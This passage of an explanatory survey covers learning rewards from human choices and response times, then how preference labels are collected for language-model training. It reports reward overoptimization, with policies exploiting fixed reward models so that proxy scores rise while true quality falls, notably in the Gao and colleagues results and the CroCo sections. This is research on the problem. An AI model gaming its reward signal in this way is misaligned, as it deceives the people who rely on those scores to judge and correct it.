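Response times also help distinguish fatigue from clips becoming more alike, which labels alone can't do. In the earlier example, where correct answers fell from 88% to 73%, the drift-diffusion model predicts that answers take about 70% less time if the person's caution has halved, but about 21% more if the gap between the clips has halved. This test isn't conclusive, because a tired person may also take in evidence more slowly, which has the same effect as clips becoming more alike.

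### From repeated answers to single ones

Li and colleagues used the ratio in a linear bandit, where a system must find the best of a fixed set of options and each option's value is a weighted sum of known features. For every pair it asks about, the system divides the average choice by the average decision time. It then fits the weights to these ratios by ordinary linear regression. The budget is in seconds, so slow answers use more of it. The system splits the budget into phases and drops the options with the lowest estimated values after each phase, until one is left.

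In a synthetic test with ten options and 50 queries, this method consistently beat fitting the choices alone, especially when preferences were strong. It also beat a choice-only method that was given the true preferences and used them to pick close pairs.

The team then used three existing datasets in which a total of 112 people had chosen between snacks or between gambles for food. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person and used the fitted model to generate new choices and response times. The method that used response times picked the wrong option less often on all three datasets. The simulated people had realistic tastes, caution and speed, but they followed the model perfectly, so the result doesn't show how well the method works for people who don't.

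The ratio needs averages over repeated answers to the same query, but a reinforcement learning system usually shows each pair of clips only once. Dividing each choice by its own response time and then averaging gives the wrong result, because a few very quick answers produce very large ratios. With a = 1, a true drift of 2 would be estimated at about 2.9, and a true drift of 1 at about 1.7.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, avoid the repeats by first training a model to predict the mean decision time for any pair. Let y be the choice, t the predicted mean time and r the reward gap to be fitted. The simplest loss is

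(y − r × t)²

Any error in t passes straight into r. If the true gap is 2 and the predicted time is 20% too long, the fitted gap is 1.67. Sawarni and colleagues therefore add a correction that uses the measured time T and a rough first estimate of the gap, r₀, which can come from the choices alone:

(y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

If r₀ is 1.8, which is 10% too low, and t is 20% too long, the fitted gap is 1.97. The two errors multiply rather than add, so the fitted gap can be accurate even when the estimates of r₀ and t are mediocre.

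For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, the error of the choice-only method provably grows exponentially with the size of the reward, while the error of the method that also uses response times grows only polynomially. This is because choices approach certainty much faster than response times approach zero, as the table shows. The response-time method also works with neural networks and doesn't need to control which queries people see, so it could run on data that someone else has collected.

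The experiments support the theory but assume that its model of human behaviour is correct. The largest used a dataset of about 500,000 text-to-image examples. An existing scoring model supplied the true reward, and the drift-diffusion model generated every choice and response time. Under these conditions, the corrected loss led to much lower error than fitting choices alone.

### People who want different things

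Labels from several people raise another problem. Suppose 75% of labellers mildly prefer clip A, with a drift of 1, and 25% strongly prefer clip B, with a drift of 4 towards it. The average preference is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25, in favour of B. But A wins 66% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to the pooled choices ranks A first, and collecting more labels doesn't fix this. The plain ratio of mean choice to mean response time also fails, because the pooled mean choice is positive and dividing it by a positive time keeps it positive.

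Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* by weighting each answer according to how long it took. They derive the only smooth weighting under which, for any drift v, the weighted answers of people with that drift average exactly v. Averaging the weighted answers over everyone gives the average preference, even if the labellers are anonymous and each answers a single query.

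When a = 1, an answer has a weight of 3.0 after 0.25 units of time, 1.0 after 0.5 units, and less than 0.01 after 2 units. In the example, the people who strongly prefer B answer about three times as fast as the others, so their answers get enough weight to tip the average towards B.

Inferring strength of preference from response time gives people who answer quickly more influence, which may not be justified. Echenique and colleagues aim to maximize average utility, which assumes that strength of preference is comparable between people. But someone who answers fast out of habit would count for more than someone with the same preference who deliberates.

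The weights depend on the boundary a, which the team estimates from how often very quick answers occur. A high boundary makes such answers rare whatever the person prefers. In simulations, the choice-only method's error eventually stopped falling as it received more labels, while the new method's error kept shrinking.

The team also used measured response times from 98 people who had chosen between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences fitted to each person's choices. From 5,000 anonymous answers, the new method recovered a direction about 3.6 degrees from the target, compared with about 6.5 degrees using choices alone. Both estimates are close, and the problem had only two features.

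That test used the simpler version of the method, which ignores the time people take to read the options. According to the paper's analysis, reading time can make this version greatly overestimate the boundary. The gain is therefore evidence that quick answers deserve more weight, but weaker evidence that people follow the model closely.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) presents a method meant to predict the choices of a new person or group without retraining. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes a handful of past answers as input and predicts the next one. In one version, the input also includes response times. Accuracy on simulated people was as follows.

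| Network and type of person | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer network, familiar preferences | 93.6% | 87.8% |
| Single-layer network, new preferences | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, familiar preferences | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-2, new preferences | 69.4% | 87.5% |

Including response times greatly improved predictions for new kinds of people and slightly worsened them for familiar kinds. With measured choices and response times from the 42 people in the food-gamble dataset, GPT-2 correctly predicted 70.5% of new people's choices after 16 examples, compared with 63.1% without response times. After four examples, it predicted 60.5% correctly with response times and 58.1% without.

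Sun and colleagues prove that a single-layer network that combines the examples linearly can't support this kind of adaptation from choices alone. They present this as a limit of choice data in general, but ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's preferences from choices alone, given enough varied answers from that person. Response times may still reduce the number of answers needed.

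### What else makes an answer slow

All of these methods treat a slow answer as a sign of a weak preference, but people also answer slowly because they are reading, watching, distracted or tired.

The extended drift-diffusion model adds a fixed non-decision time for taking in the options. Li and colleagues got nearly the same results when they left this time in instead of subtracting it, but in their datasets it averaged only 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, while the hardest decisions took a typical person one to two seconds. When people compare video clips, the non-decision time also includes watching them. If watching takes 2 units of time in the earlier example, the ratios for drifts of 2 and 3 become 0.39 and 0.43, so a 50% difference in strength shrinks to 10%.

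A fixed correction also assumes that every pair takes equally long to watch. But clips vary in length, and the decisive moment can come anywhere in a clip. If two robots walk identically until one falls in the last quarter of a second, nobody can choose before the fall, however strong the preference. The response time then depends mostly on when the robot fell. The drift-diffusion model does not account for this because it assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate from the start.

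A long distraction lowers the ratio much more than it lowers the weighted estimate of Echenique and colleagues. Suppose someone answers ten similar queries with a drift of 2, taking the usual 0.48 units for nine of them and 10 units for the other because the phone rang. The ratio falls from 2 to about 0.7. The weighted estimate falls only to about 1.8, because the interrupted answer gets almost no weight. But the weighting makes accidental key presses a problem, since an answer after 0.05 units has a weight of 19. Researchers usually remove extreme times first. For one of the snack datasets, Li and colleagues dropped answers faster than 0.2 seconds or more than five standard deviations slower than the mean.

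Another approach uses only the order of response times rather than their exact values. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts labels into groups within which response times should be comparable, such as all the answers from one person or one session. It then ranks the labels in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger reward gaps for the faster ones.

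Suppose a group contains one quick answer and one slow answer, and the reward model predicts gaps of 2 and 1 in favour of the clips that the person chose. The probability of the observed ranking is

e² / (e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + 1) = 0.49

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with no gap. This comparison always ranks last, which penalises a model that prefers the wrong clip. If the model predicted the larger gap for the slow answer instead, the probability would fall to 0.22. The ordinary loss, which ignores time, would be the same in both cases. With only one label in the group, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, so labels without times can go into the same fit.

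Distraction can at worst move an answer to the bottom of its group. A person who is slow at everything doesn't distort the results, because the system never compares their times with anyone else's. Grouping answers by clip length or session would account for watching time and gradual fatigue in the same way, but each added criterion makes the groups smaller.

In simulations where every group worked at a different speed, ResponseRank reached the same accuracy as choice-only fitting with 61% to 83% as much data. Shuffling the response times removed this benefit, so the benefit came from the times and not from another feature of the training method. Some of the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model, and others followed a different rule.

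### Simulated times and untested loops

The table compares how the five methods deal with these problems and where their response times came from.

| Method | Response times | Reading or watching time | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Simulated, from models fitted to real people | Assumes it is known and subtracts it | Fits each person separately |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulated | Assumes it is known, though small errors matter little | Assumes one reward function, unless the features describe the person |
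| Kaufmann and colleagues | Simulated | Compares times only within similar groups | Groups answers by person |
| Echenique and colleagues | Simulated and measured | Can estimate one fixed delay | Allows different preferences but assumes equal caution |
| Sun and colleagues | Simulated and measured | Leaves it out of the model | Averages over people with the same preferences |

If people differ in caution, Echenique and colleagues' method ends up estimating the boundary of the least cautious person. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as each type of task or labelling screen.

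None of the five papers tested response times in a full reinforcement learning loop. Kaufmann and colleagues came closest by running ResponseRank on control tasks, but the signal of preference strength there came from simulated episode returns, which are much less noisy than human response times. The measured response times come from choices about food and money, where people compare static descriptions of familiar things.

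In a full loop, the meaning of a response time would also change during training. Labellers get faster with practice, but as the policy settles, its clips become more alike and take longer to judge. A system that compared times from the whole run could not separate the two effects. Comparing times only within a labelling session would avoid most of this problem, but sessions can be small. In the two-legged walking experiments of Hu and colleagues, each session had ten queries, so there would be only ten response times to rank.

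## When preferences are collected for language models

Developers of language models collect far more preferences than researchers who train simulated robots. Meta gathered over a million comparisons for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), while Christiano and colleagues used 700 for each robot task. For a language model, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Each answer takes the place of a clip of the robot's behavior, and the reward model gives it a single score.

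### Starting from a capable model

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text and on examples of good answers before anyone compares its outputs, so it can already write reasonable answers. Even the first labels therefore cover useful behaviour, whereas the first labels for an untrained robot can only compare twitches. The prompts usually come from a fixed collection, so only the answers change during training.

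Most systems also penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

ln(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting model)

over answers that the current policy writes. At a KL of 10, the current policy is typically about 22,000 times as likely as the starting model to write its own answers.

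The penalty can be very weak. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtracted only 0.001 × KL from the reward model's score. The KL was usually below 100, so the penalty was usually below 0.1. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring response a 52.5% chance of being preferred. The team thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also slows the shift in behaviour by limiting how much each update changes the policy.

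### Three ways to collect labels

In the simplest approach, developers collect every label before preference training starts. A model writes two answers to each prompt, and people compare them. The developers then either fit a reward model to the labels or train the policy on them directly, as in DPO.

A second approach repeats the collection in rounds. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes the steps:

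1. Update the policy using all the labels so far.
2. Draw a large set of prompts and have the updated models write two answers to each.
3. Collect a preference for each pair, then start the next round.

Updating a large model is expensive, which is why each round uses so many queries.

In the third approach, a program labels new answers throughout training. The current policy generates a batch of answers, a reward model or another language model judges them, and the policy trains on the result before generating the next batch. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used a version of this in *RLHF Workflow* because open-source groups can rarely afford to collect human feedback during training. They fitted a preference model to public datasets and used it in place of human labelers.

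Researchers often call this online training, although the human judgements behind the program's new labels may be months old. In the 2017 experiments, by contrast, people labelled new behaviour throughout training.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Language models can exploit a reward model fitted to fixed labels, much as the Atari agents exploited frozen ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their simulated teacher, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller reward models to the resulting labels, trained policies on those models, and used the gold model to measure the policies' true quality.

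The smaller model's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d × (u − w ln d)

where u and w are fitted constants. Suppose u is 1 and w is 0.3. The gold score reaches its peak of 3.1 at a distance of about 10. It falls to 2.0 at a distance of 20 and to zero at 28, where the policy is no better than the starting model.

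Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different errors. Random errors in the reward model lower u, because the true score rises more slowly than the predicted one. Most of w comes from extrapolation beyond the labelled answers, as when a reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores after the added length has stopped improving them.

Larger reward models had a smaller w, and more labels also led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A stronger KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier but didn't improve it at any given distance. In these experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

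Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of collecting new labels and fitting a new reward model k times along the way. Each round covers a distance of d/k, so the total is

d × (u − w ln d + w ln k)

In the example, at a distance of 10, the final score is 3.1 with one round, 5.2 with two and 7.3 with four. Each doubling adds 2.1, so the third and fourth rounds together add only as much as the second.

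This estimate comes from a calculation, not an experiment with repeated rounds. It assumes that u and w are the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail when the rounds become very short. It also ignores the label budget. Splitting 10,000 labels over ten rounds leaves 1,000 new ones per round, too few for a useful reward model unless it also trains on the earlier labels.

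Bai and colleagues saw a similar problem with human labels. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained the policy on one of them. The two reward models' scores agreed early in training, but later the model that supplied the reward scored the policy higher than the other did.

Methods that skip the reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4 judges quality. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the size of the preference dataset. A developer therefore can't use the formula to work out how many extra labels would be as useful as another round.

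### New labels from people

Bai and colleagues tested repeated collection with real labellers. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, and added these comparisons to the old ones. They then trained new reward models and policies on the combined data and repeated the process. Preference training tends to make a model's answers less varied, so they collected comparisons of answers from several versions of the policy at once.

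The team trained two 52-billion-parameter policies on about the same number of comparisons to separate the effect of newer labels from that of more labels. One used about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from models without preference training. The other used about 15,000 of those comparisons, 15,000 of answers from models that wrote several answers and kept the one with the highest predicted reward, and 15,000 of answers from the repeatedly trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

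This is unusually direct evidence that it matters where the labelled answers come from, because people supplied both the labels and the final judgements. But the experiment compared only one pair of training runs, and a third of the second dataset came from picking the best of several answers. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from repeated training.

The newer comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of the comparisons from the early models, 70% of those from the best-of-several models and 67% of those from the repeatedly trained policies. Meta saw a similar change over 14 weekly batches for Llama 2. As the models improved, its labellers rated a much larger share of pairs as nearly equal and had strong preferences less often. Simulated teachers with a constant beta show the same pattern when late clips are all good.

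For its next generation of models, Meta had people compare answers from two different models, which may have made the answers easier to tell apart. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new human preferences. Meta trained the reward model on all the preferences collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. This combines the two approaches to old labels described earlier for Atari, which were to keep them all or to drop the oldest.

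Collecting new rounds of preferences doesn't help if people are asked the wrong question. To find weaknesses, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two answers, so the labels showed what to avoid but gave little guidance on what a very good answer to a harmful request looks like. Some early policies responded to any sign of displeasure by recommending therapy. The team proposed asking people for the best answer instead.

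### Online and offline training from the same labels

Developers can also keep the human labels fixed and change only the answers that the policy trains on. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A preference model with 11 billion parameters, used in place of people, labelled a fixed dataset for each task.

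The team trained the offline policies directly on this dataset. For the online policies, the team fitted a smaller preference model to the same dataset and used it to label pairs of answers that the policy generated during training. All the policies had 770 million parameters and used the same loss, which is closely related to DPO's. Online training reached higher peak performance on all four tasks, with the largest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness, although the team had tuned only the offline runs extensively.

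One possible explanation was that online training covers a wider range of answers. To test this, the team saved every pair of answers from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a policy offline on them. In the original order, this data would reproduce the online run exactly. Training on the shuffled data did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chat task. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, so the answers only need to roughly match the current policy.

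Training offline on better answers didn't close the gap either. When both answers in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, offline training barely improved on the starting model. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better, probably because such answers were close to what the policy generated at the start of training.

The offline policies correctly identified the winning answer in 60% to 70% of pairs from the fixed dataset, compared with less than 50% for the online policies, but they wrote worse answers. A DPO-style loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers. Suppose training lowers the winning answer's probability from 1% to 0.5% and the losing answer's from 1% to 0.1%. The winner is now five times as likely as the loser, but the probability that both lost has gone to answers that nobody has compared. Tang and colleagues found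 that winning answers did become less likely, especially in offline training. An online policy would soon generate some of the unlabelled answers, and the preference model could then label them.

Larger policies narrowed the gap only slowly, even with 11 billion parameters. These results concern the timing of labels produced by a program, because neither kind of training used new human information. The smaller preference model also became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original dataset, so new human labels might have improved the online results further.

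### How often to refresh the answers

Offline and fully online training are two ends of a range. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how many updates the policy made before it generated new answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and ordinary user requests. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the others.

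The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the Math500 test and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness judged by another language model. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. A dash means the team reported no result for that setting.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
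|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 |

The offline policy trained on the starting model's own answers, so its data matched the policy at first but became outdated. Refreshing the answers every 100 updates removed its disadvantage in mathematics, and refreshing them every ten updates removed nearly all of it on AlpacaEval. *Humanline* (2025) reports that refreshing at every update gave worse results on instruction following than refreshing every 32 updates.

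Generating answers in advance also saves time. In ordinary online training, the processors that update the policy wait while it generates answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, notes that one very long answer can delay a whole batch when the model is trained to reason. Asynchronous training avoids this wait by generating new answers on some processors while others train on earlier ones, so the policy always learns from slightly old answers.

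In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how old the answers a policy learns from can be. Their policies summarised Reddit posts and learned from a fixed reward model, while a larger model measured true quality. Each run had 256 updates. The policy wrote enough answers for N updates at once, so the last of these updates used answers written N − 1 updates earlier.

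PPO did best with new answers and almost as well when N was 2, but its results worsened as N grew. Online DPO tolerated older answers much better. It still worked well when N was 4, and it was the only method to learn a reasonable amount when N was 64. At that setting, the policy wrote new answers only four times in the whole run, and some answers were 63 updates old by the time it trained on them.

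Larger policies were less sensitive to old answers. With 2.8 billion parameters, even the run with N at 64 came close to the best result. Using a larger reward model did not reduce this sensitivity. A full asynchronous system trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot about 40% faster than ordinary online training did, and the chatbot reached the same quality as judged by GPT-4.

These limits don't apply directly to other systems, because updates differ in how much they change a policy. They also describe the age of the answers, not the age of the human labels. A reward model can score an answer immediately, while a person's label may arrive after thousands of updates.

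Some methods correct for the age of old answers by weighting each one by how likely it is under the current policy compared with the policy that generated it. As the policies drift apart, a few answers can get very large weights. If 99 answers have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, a standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 4 instead of 100. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, reduce the learning rate when this number falls and adjust the baseline against which the method compares rewards. Their training stayed stable with answers 128 updates old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method using old answers matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming. Neither result shows how well these methods work with human preferences.

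### When a fixed dataset is enough

A fixed dataset can be enough if it contains the kinds of answers that the finished policy should choose between. In Tang and colleagues' chat task, training on shuffled online data nearly matched online training. The shuffled data matched online training more generally when they replaced the DPO-style loss with simple imitation of the winning answers. Larger policies also brought the shuffled data closer to the online result on two of three tasks. Coverage of these answers therefore explains more of the gap between fixed-dataset and online training for some losses and model sizes than for others.

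Such data is hard to get. The shuffled dataset existed only because the team had already run online training. If the starting model writes a certain kind of excellent answer once in 100 attempts, only about 2% of pairs will include one. If a first round of training raises that rate to 10%, 19% of the next round's pairs will include one.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) develops this idea mathematically. If ε is the permitted error and C measures how poorly the starting model covers good answers, any method that labels only the starting model's answers needs a number of labels that grows at least in proportion to

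C / ε²

In the worst case, offline learning therefore needs a lot of data when good answers are rare. Training on the policy's own answers can improve coverage from one round to the next if each batch is large enough. If the starting model already covers good answers well, C is small and training this way helps less.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) argues that online preference training mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, because this training can draw only on answers the model itself writes. A fixed dataset from a stronger model or a person could supply kinds of answers the model never writes.

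Online training can also do worse than offline training if the reward model is poor. In *CroCo* (2026), which tunes language models across languages, offline DPO rose about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases. In offline training, the reward model labelled the answers only once, so the policy could not adapt to the reward model's mistakes. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results and suggests that new machine labels are useful only while the reward model is accurate on new answers.

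A compromise is to have the current model write one large batch of answers just before training and mix the resulting pairs with older data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) does this so that a person or reward model doesn't have to judge answers throughout training.

### Current practice

Human preferences still tend to arrive in batches. Lambert, describing practice as of 2026, gives the example of a contract worth about $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The developer uses the first weeks to correct the instructions and often discards much of that data. By the fourth or fifth week, the developer aims for new labels to visibly improve the model. Larger contracts can follow very different timetables.

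Such contracts leave developers little room to choose the best time to collect preferences. Suppliers may schedule specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead, so a developer can't always delay collection until the next model is ready. If training falls behind, people may spend the final weeks comparing answers from a model that the developer no longer trusts. Lambert also notes that developers use "on-policy" loosely for data from the current family of models, even if it doesn't come from the latest version.

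Many new teams avoid these problems by using AI labels or an existing reward model. Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and he calls human preference collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. His example of a model that improved over repeated deliveries is still Llama 2, with its 14 batches. It is therefore hard to tell how often developers now collect new human preferences for their leading models.

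Automatic checks can replace preferences where an answer is clearly right or wrong. A program can compare a mathematical result with a known solution, or check that every sentence of a poem starts with a given letter. It can check each new answer with little computation, and its accuracy doesn't depend on having recent human labels. Lanchantin and colleagues combined a mathematics checker with a reward model for ordinary requests in the same training run, and got better average results across both kinds of task than from training on either alone.
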